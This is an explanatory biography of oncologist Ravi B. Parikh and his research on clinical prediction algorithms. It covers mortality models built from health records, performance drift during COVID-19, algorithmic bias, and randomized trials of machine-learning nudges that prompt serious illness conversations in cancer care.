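# Ravi B. Parikh: cancer doctor and researcher on AI in medicine

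## Training, posts at Penn and Emory, and the turn to clinical AI

Ravi B. Parikh is an American oncologist and health-policy researcher who studies what happens when hospitals use prediction algorithms and other AI tools in cancer care. He treats genitourinary cancers (those of the urinary tract and the male reproductive organs) at Emory University's Winship Cancer Institute in Atlanta. He also directs the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab, which tests algorithms in working clinics. A different Ravi Parikh, an ophthalmologist, also publishes on AI.

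Parikh's work is relevant to regulators, insurers and hospitals, which have to decide which medical AI tools to allow and pay for, often knowing little about what the tools do for patients. In an Emory University interview, *Dr. Ravi Parikh Advances Ethical AI in Healthcare*, he said that most available tools lack rigorous prospective data, meaning results from patients followed over time once a tool is in use. His lab runs trials to collect such data, measuring outcomes such as how many additional palliative care consultations or colon cancer screenings result from using a tool. He also writes on how governments should regulate medical AI, who should pay for it and who is liable when it fails.

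Most of this research starts from the electronic health record, a hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient, including diagnoses, laboratory results and past visits. Developers fit a prediction model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model then estimates a probability from a new patient's record, such as the patient's chance of dying within 180 days. The hospital picks a cut-off, and the software flags every patient above it.

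A prediction helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, so Parikh's teams often pair predictions with nudges. The Penn Medicine Nudge Unit defines a nudge as a change in how information or choices are presented that guides a decision without restricting it. A nudge may be a reminder, a comparison with colleagues, or a default order that takes effect unless the clinician opts out. In these projects, clinicians are usually deciding whether to hold a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about prognosis, goals and wishes for care near the end of life. In others, they are deciding whether to refer the patient to palliative care, specialist care for symptoms and quality of life that can be given alongside cancer treatment.

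### Education and posts

Parikh earned a bachelor's degree in psychology from Harvard in 2009. In 2014, he completed his studies at Harvard Medical School and earned a master's in public policy from Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government, according to the Perelman School of Medicine's *Ravi B. Parikh, MD, MPP*.

In 2010, before his clinical work, Parikh was a Rappaport Fellow at the Massachusetts State House. He worked on accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that are jointly responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. The Penn Healthcare Transformation Institute's biography, *Ravi Parikh, MD, MPP*, credits him with recommendations that went into the state's 2012 payment reform law, but does not identify them.

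He then trained in internal medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and in hematology and oncology at the University of Pennsylvania. His biographies do not give dates for either. Journal bylines list him at the Brigham in February 2016 and suggest he was in Penn's division of hematology and oncology by July 2018. Winship Cancer Institute's *Ravi B. Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP* gives 2019 as the year he began to practice.

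He stayed at Penn after the fellowship. He was an instructor in medical ethics and health policy in February 2020 and an assistant professor by April 2021. He also saw patients at the Corporal Michael J. Crescenz VA Medical Center, the veterans' hospital in Philadelphia.

On September 1, 2024, Parikh moved to Emory as associate professor of hematology and medical oncology. Winship Cancer Institute also made him medical director of its Data and Technology Applications Shared Resource, which serves the institute's researchers and clinicians. He is responsible for the service's scientific strategy and daily operations, and for developing AI applications for patient care at Winship.

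After moving to Emory, Parikh kept one Penn title, as associate director of the Parity Center at Penn's medical school. The center's profile, *Ravi Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP*, still lists that title next to his Emory posts. The profile puts his directorship of the lab in the past tense, but Winship and Emory describe him as its current director. The Emory accounts are more reliable on this point because the lab's work is now based there.

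### From palliative care to prediction

Parikh's interest in algorithms grew out of his work on palliative care and health costs. According to a HuffPost contributor biography written during his residency, he was active in the care of older adults and in health policy as a medical student. His *New England Journal of Medicine* articles listed in *Research* include one on early specialist palliative care, one on the fiftieth anniversary of the Older Americans Act and one on teaching doctors to be careful with costs. Both subjects depend on identifying the right patients, because someone has to notice early who needs palliative care, and a health system that wants to use its most expensive services well has to know who is at highest risk.

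*Integrating Predictive Analytics Into High-Value Care* (2016), a two-page opinion article in *JAMA* by Parikh and his Brigham colleagues Meetali Kakad and David Bates, proposed using patient records to predict risk. American health care cost twice as much as care in most industrialized countries, they wrote, and one way to get more for the money was to concentrate expensive resources on high-risk patients. Some health systems already sorted patients by risk, using old insurance claims or standard scores, but doctors found it hard to apply these categories to individual patients. Electronic health records could give an individual's risk in real time. They called the approach "precision delivery", by analogy with precision medicine, which uses a patient's genes to choose a treatment. Precision delivery would use the patient's electronic data to decide how much care to provide and when.

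They offered three main examples:

- Kaiser Permanente of Northern California used data from more than 600,000 births to estimate a newborn's risk of early sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Doctors used the score to decide on antibiotics, and the estimated fall in antibiotic use was 33% to 60%.
- Parkland, a health system in Texas, predicted readmission among heart failure patients from 29 factors available within a day of admission. The 228 patients at high risk got extra education, telephone calls and early appointments. Readmission within 30 days among all heart failure patients in the study fell from 26% to 21%.
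- The Veterans Health Administration scored its primary care patients for risk of hospitalization and death, and nurse care managers used the scores to guide services. Practices that had gone furthest in adopting team-based care had 188 emergency visits per 1,000 patients, against 245 in those that had done least.

These results support algorithms less strongly than they seem to. Parkland's figures compare patients before and after the program, so other changes could account for part of the drop, and the high-risk patients also received much additional care. The veterans' figures compare practices by how fully they had adopted care teams, so they give little evidence of what the scores themselves contributed. A randomized trial is needed to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the care around it, and Parikh later ran several.

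The more durable part of the article lists what a health system needs before prediction can help anyone. It needs integrated records that go back years and software that fits into clinicians' routine. The output has to trigger a specific action, chosen in advance and backed by evidence. The algorithm also has to adjust quickly as a patient's data change, so staff can raise or lower the "dose" of services.

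Parikh, Kakad and Bates also addressed objections that algorithms would shrink the doctor's role in handling uncertainty, endanger privacy or crowd out patients' preferences, and that doctors lacked the training to use them. They replied in part that clinicians had voiced similar doubts about electronic records a decade before. They also asserted that algorithms routinely beat unaided clinical intuition, but said doctors would still need to exercise judgment. One of their examples was a model that projects survival for patients with advanced cancer, to inform talks about end-of-life care. This use of algorithms became Parikh's main line of research.

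A year later, Parikh, Schwartz and Navathe (2017) turned the idea into a policy proposal in *Beyond Genes and Molecules*. They called for a Precision Delivery Initiative alongside the Precision Medicine Initiative, for which President Obama had requested $215 million. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Precision medicine will falter without a parallel focus on delivery, researchers say*, the plan would build predictive analytics into clinical work, use new sources of data to establish best practices, and help patients use their own data.

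The first large cancer model followed in July 2018. Elfiky, Pany and colleagues (2018), a team that included Parikh and the physician-researcher Ziad Obermeyer, found in *Development and Application of a Machine Learning Approach to Assess Short-term Mortality* that an algorithm could identify patients at high risk of dying soon after starting chemotherapy. In October 2019, *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) reported a model built from Penn's records, with the stated aim of prompting timely conversations.

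In The ASCO Post's *Using Machine Learning to Prompt Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh said oncologists need a machine's help with prognosis partly because hope makes it hard not to lean toward the better outcome with a patient in the room. He admitted that he still often overestimated survival himself. According to the summary of his later NIH grant, *Human-Machine Collaborations to Improve Prognosis and Clinical Decision-Making in Advanced Cancer*, oncology clinicians overestimate prognosis for 70% of their patients with advanced cancer. Parikh also thought clinical intuition was a powerful predictor but hard to apply to every patient on a busy clinic day.

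### The Penn units and the lab

Parikh did this research in two Penn organizations. One, the Penn Center for Cancer Care Innovation (PC3I), opened at the university's Abramson Cancer Center in 2018. It aims to create, test and spread better ways of delivering cancer care, from screening to the end of life, according to PC3I's *About*. Parikh was an associate director and ran its Program in Augmented and Artificial Intelligence, according to PC3I's *Ravi Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP*.

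The Penn Medicine Nudge Unit dates from 2016 and designs nudges for clinicians and patients inside Penn's own health system. In its first five years it worked on more than 100 projects, over 25 of them randomized trials. Parikh appears never to have held a post there. Perelman School of Medicine listed six titles for him in March 2023, none of them in the Nudge Unit, and the unit's published history names Mitesh Patel, Rinad Beidas and Kit Delgado as its directors without mentioning Parikh. But he worked closely with Patel, then the unit's director, whom Penn Medicine identified as senior author of the randomized trial that combined a mortality model with nudges to oncologists. The two also appear among the leaders of a related project in PC3I's *Connected Health Approaches to Improve Serious Illness Communication*, which explored whether patients' reported symptoms and step counts could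 prompt serious illness conversations.

Parikh started the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab while he was an assistant professor at Penn. In *Dr. Ravi Parikh Launches the Human Algorithm Collaboration Laboratory (HACLab)*, an interview with Penn's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics, he said the group would ask clinicians and patients what an algorithm should contain, how it should present its output and how many false alarms they would tolerate, then build practical models based on the answers. Most of its projects would not advance machine learning itself. According to the Healthcare Transformation Institute's *HACLab Website is Now Live!*, the lab was moving from developing and validating AI on computers to putting it into use, and had written a "playbook" for testing AI in different care settings.

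The "collaboration" in the lab's name refers to how it designs its trials. Parikh told CHIBE that the lab usually compares care that combines an algorithm and a human against existing practice, and very rarely tests one against the other. He expected the combination to do better because clinicians learn a great deal about prognosis just by looking at a patient, which he called "information that the machine will never have". He also doubted that accuracy would be enough, since a stubborn doctor may ignore even a perfect prediction.

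After moving to Emory University, Parikh came to expect more of AI. He told the university that autonomous AI agents might match or surpass people in prognosis or treatment decisions, perhaps within a few years. If they do, trials will have to measure what the clinician and the algorithm each add to the other. His publications also cover a wider range of topics. The 2026 articles that Winship Cancer Institute lists deal with chatbots, digital twins (computer simulations that stand in for patients) and a Utah program in which AI renews prescriptions.

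### Collaborators

Christopher Manz has been Parikh's closest partner on mortality models and nudges, and added work on symptoms and physical activity that patients report or record at home. Justin Bekelman, a radiation oncologist, is the founding director of PC3I, according to PC3I's *Justin Bekelman*. He mentored Parikh on the federal grant and worked with him to take the nudge work from Penn to community cancer practices. The grant's other mentor, the biostatistician Jinbo Chen, worked on building and validating the models and detecting performance drift, a change in a model's accuracy after it goes into use.

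Amol Navathe, a physician and health economist, has worked on both the clinical research and the policy writing. He, Parikh and the statistician Kristin Linn have studied racial bias in the risk score that the veterans' health system uses, and Navathe co-wrote the 2017 proposal. Before the chemotherapy study, Obermeyer and R. Bernacki argued in a 2015 article for earlier conversations with cancer patients. Obermeyer later wrote an article in *Science* with Parikh and Navathe about regulating predictive algorithms.

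Parikh's projects with Ronac Mamtani focus more on cancer drugs than on software. The two use records from routine care to study how drugs perform in patients who would not have qualified for the original trials, and how many patients receive drugs whose benefit later studies fail to confirm. Ezekiel Emanuel brought expertise in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. He and Parikh won a grant to use machine learning and data on tens of millions of people for risk adjustment, the method by which Medicare pays insurers more for sicker members. Both men and Navathe co-wrote an article on a machine-learning model for risk adjustment, published in April 2026.

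### Grants, awards and company ties

Parikh's main personal grant was a K08, a career award from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for clinicians training as researchers. It ran from July 2021 to June 2026 and provided $231,174 in its first fiscal year. Parikh proposed to add patient-generated data to the existing mortality model, to survey oncologists nationally about how best to present its predictions, and to test systems that combine a clinician's estimate with the algorithm's. The grant moved with him to Emory, which NIH lists as the recipient of $193,023 for fiscal year 2024.

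Foundations paid for much of the work on palliative care. According to CHIBE's *Penn and Tennessee Oncology Team Win Grant to Use Behavioral Economics*, the Emerson Collective gave $600,000 over two years to a project that Parikh led with Tennessee Oncology, a community practice. The National Palliative Care Research Center made him a Kornfeld Scholar in 2020, and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network Foundation gave him a Young Investigator Award in 2021, according to Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2021). He also holds young investigator awards from the Conquer Cancer Foundation and the Prostate Cancer Foundation. From 2023 to 2025 he was the Gilbert S. Omenn Fellow at the National Academy of Medicine, which brings early-career physician-scientists into its health policy studies through the fellowship.

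His ties to industry have grown along with his research. In 2016, when Bates disclosed stakes in several makers of clinical software, Parikh reported nothing. By February 2020 he owned shares in Google, Merck and GNS Healthcare, and advised GNS Healthcare. The disclosure that the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) holds for him, last updated on May 1, 2026, is much longer. ASCO's *Ravi Parikh* lists:

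- shares or other ownership interests in Merck, Bristol-Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, GNS Healthcare, Onc.AI, Thyme Care, Mendel AI, Main Street Health and Optinosis;
- consulting or advisory roles with Onc.AI, Thyme Care, Mendel AI, Main Street Health, Optinosis, Humana, Biofourmis, ConcertAI, G1 Therapeutics, Archetype Therapeutics and Klick;
- research funding to his institution from Mendel AI, the Emerson Collective, the Prostate Cancer Foundation, Arnold Ventures, the Commonwealth Fund and Schmidt Futures;
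- an honorarium from Wake Forest School of Medicine, and a patent interest in technology that feeds patients' own reports into health-record algorithms.

Parikh is a paid adviser to five companies and a part owner of each, and one of them, Mendel AI, also funds research at his institution. The patent is closely related to his published work. In *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data*, Parikh, Hasler and colleagues (2022) tested models that use patients' reports as well as their records.

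He has also advised public and nonprofit bodies. The *Advising* page of his website lists the committee that advises Medicare on the evidence for covering treatments and technologies, a National Academies workshop on managing AI risk, and the board of the Coalition to Transform Advanced Care, a nonprofit concerned with serious illness. The page also describes his guidance to companies on training and validating AI.

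## Prediction models built and checked on patient records

Most of Parikh's work on serious illness conversations relies on one model, which Penn's oncology clinics have used since January 2019 to predict death within 180 days of a visit.

### From the record to a flag

The developers took three kinds of data from the electronic health record: basic facts such as age and sex, diagnosis codes, and results from laboratory tests and some heart tracings. They sorted the diagnosis codes into 31 illness groups and counted how often each group appeared in the patient's whole history and in the past 180 days. For each of the 100 most common laboratory results, they took the first, last, highest and lowest values of the past 180 days, along with the spread, the number of results and the share doctors ordered urgently. They then removed variables that never changed or largely repeated others, which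 left 559 variables.

To build the model from incomplete records, Parikh and colleagues replaced missing counts with zero and other missing values with the median for all patients. A patient with no recent blood tests could therefore look like one with ordinary results, which became important in 2020.

Penn used a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blood value is below a certain level, and each new tree corrects errors in the earlier ones. The most influential variable was the patient's latest level of albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in serious illness. Counts of cancer diagnosis codes came next.

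The software calculated scores every Thursday for upcoming appointments, and the program flagged patients whose risk of death was 10% or more. A low cut-off catches more of the patients who will die but also flags many who will live. The team had used a 30% cut-off in an earlier test at one practice.

### Accuracy before the pandemic

The studies mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its risk estimates are too high.

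The 2018 chemotherapy study had the highest AUC, 0.940 for death within 30 days. Its AUC for death within 180 days was 0.870. Elfiky and colleagues used records of 26,946 patients who started 51,774 courses of chemotherapy at Dana-Farber/Brigham and Women's Cancer Center in Boston between 2004 and 2014. They built the model mainly on records up to 2011 and tested it on 9,114 later patients. Among patients whose chemotherapy was meant to control the disease rather than cure it, 22.6% of the highest-risk tenth died within 30 days, compared with none of the lowest-risk tenth.

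The model also predicted one-year deaths better than averages from published drug trials, with an AUC of 0.771 against 0.555. Trial averages are a weak baseline, because they give every patient on the same drugs the same risk. For deaths within 180 days, the model's AUC fell from 0.887 for patients treated in 2012 to 0.837 for those treated in 2014. Elfiky and colleagues recommended retraining such a model every year or every quarter.

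The 2019 study covered 26,525 patients seen at 11 Penn sites in the first half of 2016, of whom 4.0% died within 180 days. Parikh and colleagues built three models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted variables, had an AUC of 0.86. Gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.87, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.88. The differences were not statistically significant. The newer methods did better among the patients with the highest scores, who are the ones a clinic would act on. When each model flagged 2% of patients, about half of those flagged by the newer methods died within 180 days, compared with 44.7% for logistic regression.

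Of every 100 patients the random forest flagged, 51 died within 180 days. It flagged 2% of patients, so there were 4,900 unflagged patients for every 100 flagged. About 167 of those 4,900 (3.4%) also died. The model therefore flagged 51 of the roughly 218 patients who died, or 23%. Its overall accuracy was still 96%, but a model that predicted survival for everyone would have scored about the same.

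Parikh's team also asked 15 clinicians at a community practice to review patients whom an early version of the model had flagged. Over four weeks, the clinicians reviewed 171 patients and judged about 59% suitable for a serious illness conversation. The patients they chose had almost the same average predicted risk as the others (67% against 64%), so something other than the score guided their choice. The clinicians saw only flagged patients, so the survey did not cover those the model missed.

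Manz, Chen and colleagues (2020) then tested the model on new patients in *Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 180-Day Mortality*, published in *JAMA Oncology*. Among 24,582 Penn patients, the AUC was 0.89, ranging from 0.74 to 0.96 by type of cancer. At a cut-off of 40% predicted risk, 45.2% of flagged patients died within 180 days, compared with 3.1% of the rest. According to Physician's Weekly, the estimates were close to actual death rates up to a risk of about 10% and too high above that. Overestimates do limited harm when the score only triggers a reminder, but they would matter more if a doctor quoted the number to a patient.

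These studies showed that patient records contain enough information to rank patients by risk, but not that the ranking helps anyone. Elfiky and colleagues called for a randomized trial, and Penn then ran one.

### Performance drift during the pandemic

The model was in daily use when COVID-19 changed how patients received care. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 237,336 visits to 18 Penn oncology clinics. They compared the period from January 2019 to February 2020 with the period from June to December 2020, and treated the first three months of the pandemic as a transition.

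For the scores and the share of visits flagged, they used an interrupted time series, which separates a sudden change from a trend already under way. The equation is:

Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·P + β3·t·P

Y is the monthly figure, t is time in months, and P is 0 before the pandemic and 1 in the later period. β1 is the trend before the pandemic, β2 is the sudden jump, and β3 is the change in trend.

| Measure | Before the pandemic | June–December 2020 |
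|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Patients who died within 180 days, as a share of visits | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Deaths the model had flagged (true positive rate) | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Visits with no laboratory results in the past 180 days | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |

KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reported that the algorithm got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. But the closest figure in the 2022 preprint is a 6.8-point fall in visits flagged, which measures how often the alert fired, not how accurate it was. The accuracy measure that fell was the true positive rate, the share of deceased patients whom the model had flagged. It fell 16.5 points when the researchers used each patient's first visit in a period and 11.7 points when they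 used a random visit.

The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports no marked decline in discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk, measured by the AUC) or calibration (how well predicted risks match actual death rates). A model can still miss many more deaths without such a decline. If most patients' scores fall by a similar amount, their order barely changes, but fewer of them reach a fixed 10% cut-off. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore have noticed little change.

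Missing blood tests are the most likely cause of the fall in average predicted risk. Patients put off care during the pandemic, and visits without recent laboratory results had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for other visits. But going by the preprint's averages, the increase in such visits explains only about 0.9 points of the 2.2-point fall. Scores also fell among patients who had tests, from about 16% to 14%. Telemedicine explains less, since the average score was 10.3% for remote visits and 11.2% for in-person visits. Patients may also have differed in ways the record does not capture, such as the extent of their cancer.

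The share of visits flagged began to recover in the second half of 2020, rising about 0.8 percentage points a month. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt clinicians to have a conversation with patients who needed one, and that those conversations might have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy. He also said many institutions do not routinely monitor their algorithms.

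Some medical centers also use prediction models without independently checking them first. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested a mortality score sold by Epic, a large maker of health-record software, in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*. Medical centers were already using the score, but the researchers knew of no earlier independent validation.

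### Drift in the veterans' risk score

Parikh's later drift study covered the whole Veterans Health Administration, a national health system whose Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The score ranks that risk from 0 to 99, and several of the system's programs treat 90 or more as high risk. For the study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 7.2 million veterans, using outcomes from 2017 to 2021.

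The positive predictive value, the share of high-risk veterans who were later hospitalized or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. That meant about 18,000 more false alarms in the final year than at the earlier rate. The study found no significant change before the pandemic.

Kolla and colleagues point to two causes: fewer hospitalizations and deaths, and shifts in 19 of the score's inputs, mostly measures of visits, hospital stays and laboratory results. Their figures suggest that the drop in hospitalizations and deaths did most of the work. Because the score is a rank, it always puts about 10% of veterans in the high-risk group. The positive predictive value then follows from simple arithmetic:

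positive predictive value = true positive rate × share of veterans with the outcome ÷ share flagged

The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the true positive rate barely changed, from about 48.4% to 47.8%. Had that rate stayed at 48.4%, the positive predictive value would still have dropped to about 14.4%. Retraining the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift. The score still flagged nearly the same proportion of the veterans who had the outcome, but because there were fewer of them and the quota of flags was fixed, they made up a smaller share of those flagged. The predicted risks did become less reliable for the veterans with the highest scores.

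This affects how the system judges its own care. One of its quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But the patients receiving these visits changed over the same years, as the share who survived 90 days without being hospitalized rose from 61% to 69%. Parikh told HMP Global Learning Network that palliative care can also help patients who are not close to death, so these visits were not necessarily wasted.

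Kolla and colleagues recommend choosing what to monitor based on how the score is used. A program that offers palliative care should monitor the true positive rate, because a missed patient loses the chance of timely care. One that triggers costly interventions should monitor false alarms. They suggest adjusting the model's output (recalibration) for small, frequent shifts and retraining the model itself on new data for large, lasting ones. They also propose regular audits.

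### Bias and competing definitions of fairness

A model can be accurate overall and still fail one group of patients. In *Addressing Bias in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (*JAMA* viewpoint, 2019), Parikh, Stephanie Teeple and Amol Navathe distinguished two kinds of bias. Statistical bias means that a model's estimate differs from the truth, for instance because its data include too few patients of some kind. Social bias means unfair care that leads to worse outcomes for a group. Better data can correct statistical bias, but a model that accurately predicts the results of unfair care may help that care continue.

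The Boston chemotherapy study checked whether its model was equally accurate for white and nonwhite patients. For deaths within 30 days, the AUC was 0.940 for white patients and 0.941 for nonwhite patients, and for deaths within 180 days it was 0.870 for both. *Fairness in predicting cancer mortality across racial subgroups* (2024), a study from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, likewise defines racial bias as unequal performance between racial groups. Equal AUCs show that a model ranks patients equally well within each group, but a single cut-off could still miss more deaths in one group than in the other. The Boston study also combined all nonwhite patients into one group, which accounted for 11% of the chemotherapy courses it tested.

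Sometimes the problem is the outcome a model predicts. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

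Medicare's risk-adjustment score also predicts spending. A payment formula is usually considered fair to a group if predicted spending matches actual spending. But rural patients who live far from doctors may be diagnosed less often and use less care than they need, so a score could predict their spending correctly and still understate how sick they are. The veterans' score may have a similar problem, since hospitalization depends partly on access to a hospital. Kolla and colleagues report their main results for all veterans together, so these results do not show whether the drift affected Black veterans, about 18% of the population, more than others.

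Parikh and Navathe returned to these conflicts with Madison Coots, Kristin Linn and Sharad Goel in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2025), an *Annual Review of Public Health* article. It sorts complaints about fairness into four kinds: that a model uses race as an input, selects groups at different rates, makes errors at different rates across groups, or predicts a biased outcome.

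A model usually can't satisfy all of these at once when groups differ in risk. Take two groups of 1,000 patients, with 100 deaths in group A and 50 in group B. Suppose that in each group, a model flags half of the patients who die, and half of the patients it flags die. It flags 100 people in group A and 50 in group B. The two groups are equal on those two measures, but the model wrongly flags 50 of the 900 survivors in group A (5.6%) and only 25 of the 950 in group B (2.6%). A clinic could flag equal numbers only by passing over higher-risk patients in A or flagging lower-risk ones in B.

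Coots and colleagues examined seven disputed health algorithms and concluded that popular fixes can leave patients of every racial group worse off. Removing race from a model, for example, can make its estimates less accurate for everyone. They propose judging algorithms by their consequences for patients and making the trade-offs explicit. This is more useful to a hospital than a rule that error rates must match across groups, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide how much a missed patient matters compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from patient records.

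### Re-creating drug trials from records

Parikh has also used risk prediction to study whether the results of cancer drug trials apply to ordinary patients. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, reports that patients in routine care often don't live as long as trial participants on the same drugs, with a median gap of six months in some studies. This may be because doctors enroll patients who already have a better outlook, regardless of the entry rules. Strict entry rules are the usual explanation, but when researchers simulated different rules for lung cancer trials, the estimated benefit of the drugs changed little.

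To test this, Parikh, Ronac Mamtani and their colleagues built TrialTranslator, which uses trial emulation. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* describes this method as writing the protocol of an ideal randomized trial and then following it as closely as possible with existing records. The team's records came from Flatiron Health, a company that pools data from cancer clinics across the United States.

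The team first trained models to predict survival in each type of cancer. For each trial, it then found patients who had received either the tested or the comparison treatment and met the main entry criteria. It divided them into low-, medium- and high-risk groups by predicted survival. Within each risk group, it weighted patients so that the two treatment groups had similar recorded characteristics, and then compared survival.

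The team repeated this for 11 landmark trials in the four most common advanced solid cancers. Low- and medium-risk patients lived about as long as the trial participants and benefited similarly from treatment. High-risk patients died significantly sooner and benefited less. A doctor who quotes the trial result to a high-risk patient may therefore promise too much, even if that patient would have qualified for the trial.

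This is stronger evidence about survival, which can be read from the records, than about the drugs' benefit, which has to be estimated by comparing patients whose doctors chose different treatments for them. If doctors gave the gentler drug to frailer patients and did not record the frailty, the weighting could not correct for it. The team repeated the analysis in subgroups, in patients held back from model building and in partly simulated data, and the results held. Those checks make an error in the method less likely, but they cannot account for reasons for treatment that nobody wrote down. A trial that randomly assigned treatment to high-risk patients could measure the benefit directly.

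## Randomized trials of algorithms and of people working with them

Parikh's main trials in cancer care test algorithms that prompt earlier conversations and palliative care for seriously ill patients, and algorithms that help research staff find patients who qualify for drug trials.

### Reminders to hold conversations

In June 2019, Parikh, Christopher Manz and Mitesh Patel began a trial in nine oncology clinics to test whether predictions from Penn's mortality model, combined with nudges, would lead clinicians to hold more serious illness conversations. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) reported the first results, from 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*.

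The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. The researchers combined the two smallest clinics, leaving eight groups, which all continued with usual care for four weeks. Two more groups then started the intervention every four weeks, so all eight had it by the fifth four-week period. The researchers adjusted for clinic and calendar period because the staggered start made visits under usual care quite different from visits with the intervention. For example, gastrointestinal cancer clinics accounted for 5% of visits under usual care and 20% of visits with the intervention.

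Clinicians in the intervention received:

- an email every Thursday with the number of conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a comparison with their colleagues;
- a link to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of death, with a minimum of 10%;
- a text message on the morning of each listed patient's visit, unless the clinician had opted out or the patient had had a conversation in the past two months.

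Under usual care at Penn, every clinician had already trained with a conversation guide at least three months before the trial and had received weekly emails for about a year comparing their numbers with their colleagues'. The trial therefore measured what a revised email, the list and the text messages added to an existing program.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial covered 20,506 patients.

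| Visits with a documented conversation | Usual care | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 2020 report | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk patients, 2020 report | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| All patients, 2023 report | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| High-risk patients, 2023 report | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients, 2023 report | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The rate of conversations with high-risk patients roughly quadrupled, but the nudges probably didn't cause all of the increase. In the 2023 figures, the odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient were 4.5 times as high with the nudges before adjustment, and 2.6 times as high after adjustment for clinic and period. The later weeks are also weaker evidence than the earlier ones, because from week 17 on no clinic was still giving usual care and could serve as a same-time comparison.

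The researchers counted a conversation when a clinician filed a note using a set template. Nobody recorded the conversations themselves, according to a later analysis of the trial, *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*. In the 2020 counts for high-risk patients, clinicians filed 47 other planning notes under usual care and 46 with the nudges, over a similar number of visits, which suggests that they did not simply switch from those notes to the template. But some clinicians may have been having these conversations all along and writing them up in ordinary visit notes, which the trial did not count.

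More than half of the conversations in the intervention period (328 of 632 in the 2020 report) were with patients the model had not flagged. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about prognosis and began doing so for all their patients. The weekly email is another possible cause, since it counted conversations with all patients. The trial can't separate these explanations because every clinician received all parts of the intervention together. It also can't show how much the model's predictions contributed, because no group got the same reminders about patients chosen without the model.

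Manz later led a trial that selected patients by a simpler sign, the start of a treatment associated with a poor prognosis. Combined nudges to clinicians and patients raised conversation rates in that trial too, according to HealthDay (2026).

### Who responded, and who did not

Doctors' responses varied widely around the averages. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh said that most clinicians changed only a little and that a small number who "really bought into the intervention" accounted for most of the increase. A hospital with fewer such doctors might see a much smaller effect.

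Other physicians doubted the model because it flagged patients they did not consider high-risk. Parikh thought clinicians would trust it more if they could see the reasons for a prediction. The physicians' doubts have some basis, since only 35% of high-risk patients in the 2023 figures had died by the end of follow-up. Such false alarms can lead a busy doctor to ignore later messages. The model also failed to classify 44% of the patients who died as high-risk.

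For *Oncologist Perceptions of Algorithm-Based Nudges to Prompt Early Serious Illness Communication* (2022), Parikh, Manz and colleagues interviewed clinicians who had taken part. A later paper from the Penn group cites these interviews when it says that clinicians may hold back because they think patients are unwilling to have an emotional conversation, in which case reminding the doctor addresses only part of the problem.

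The later paper, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), describes a trial of nudges to both clinicians and patients. The trial enrolled 4,450 high-risk patients at Penn hospitals and community practices. All of their clinicians got the text reminders, which Penn had kept after the first trial. The researchers randomly assigned some clinical teams to receive weekly comparisons with their peers, and separately assigned some patients at random to receive a three-item questionnaire before the visit.

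Within six months, 11.2% of patients whose care included only the text reminders had a documented conversation. The figure was 11.5% with either the peer comparison or the questionnaire added, which was not a significant difference. With both added, it was 14.1%, which only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049). Palliative care referrals and aggressive care at the end of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

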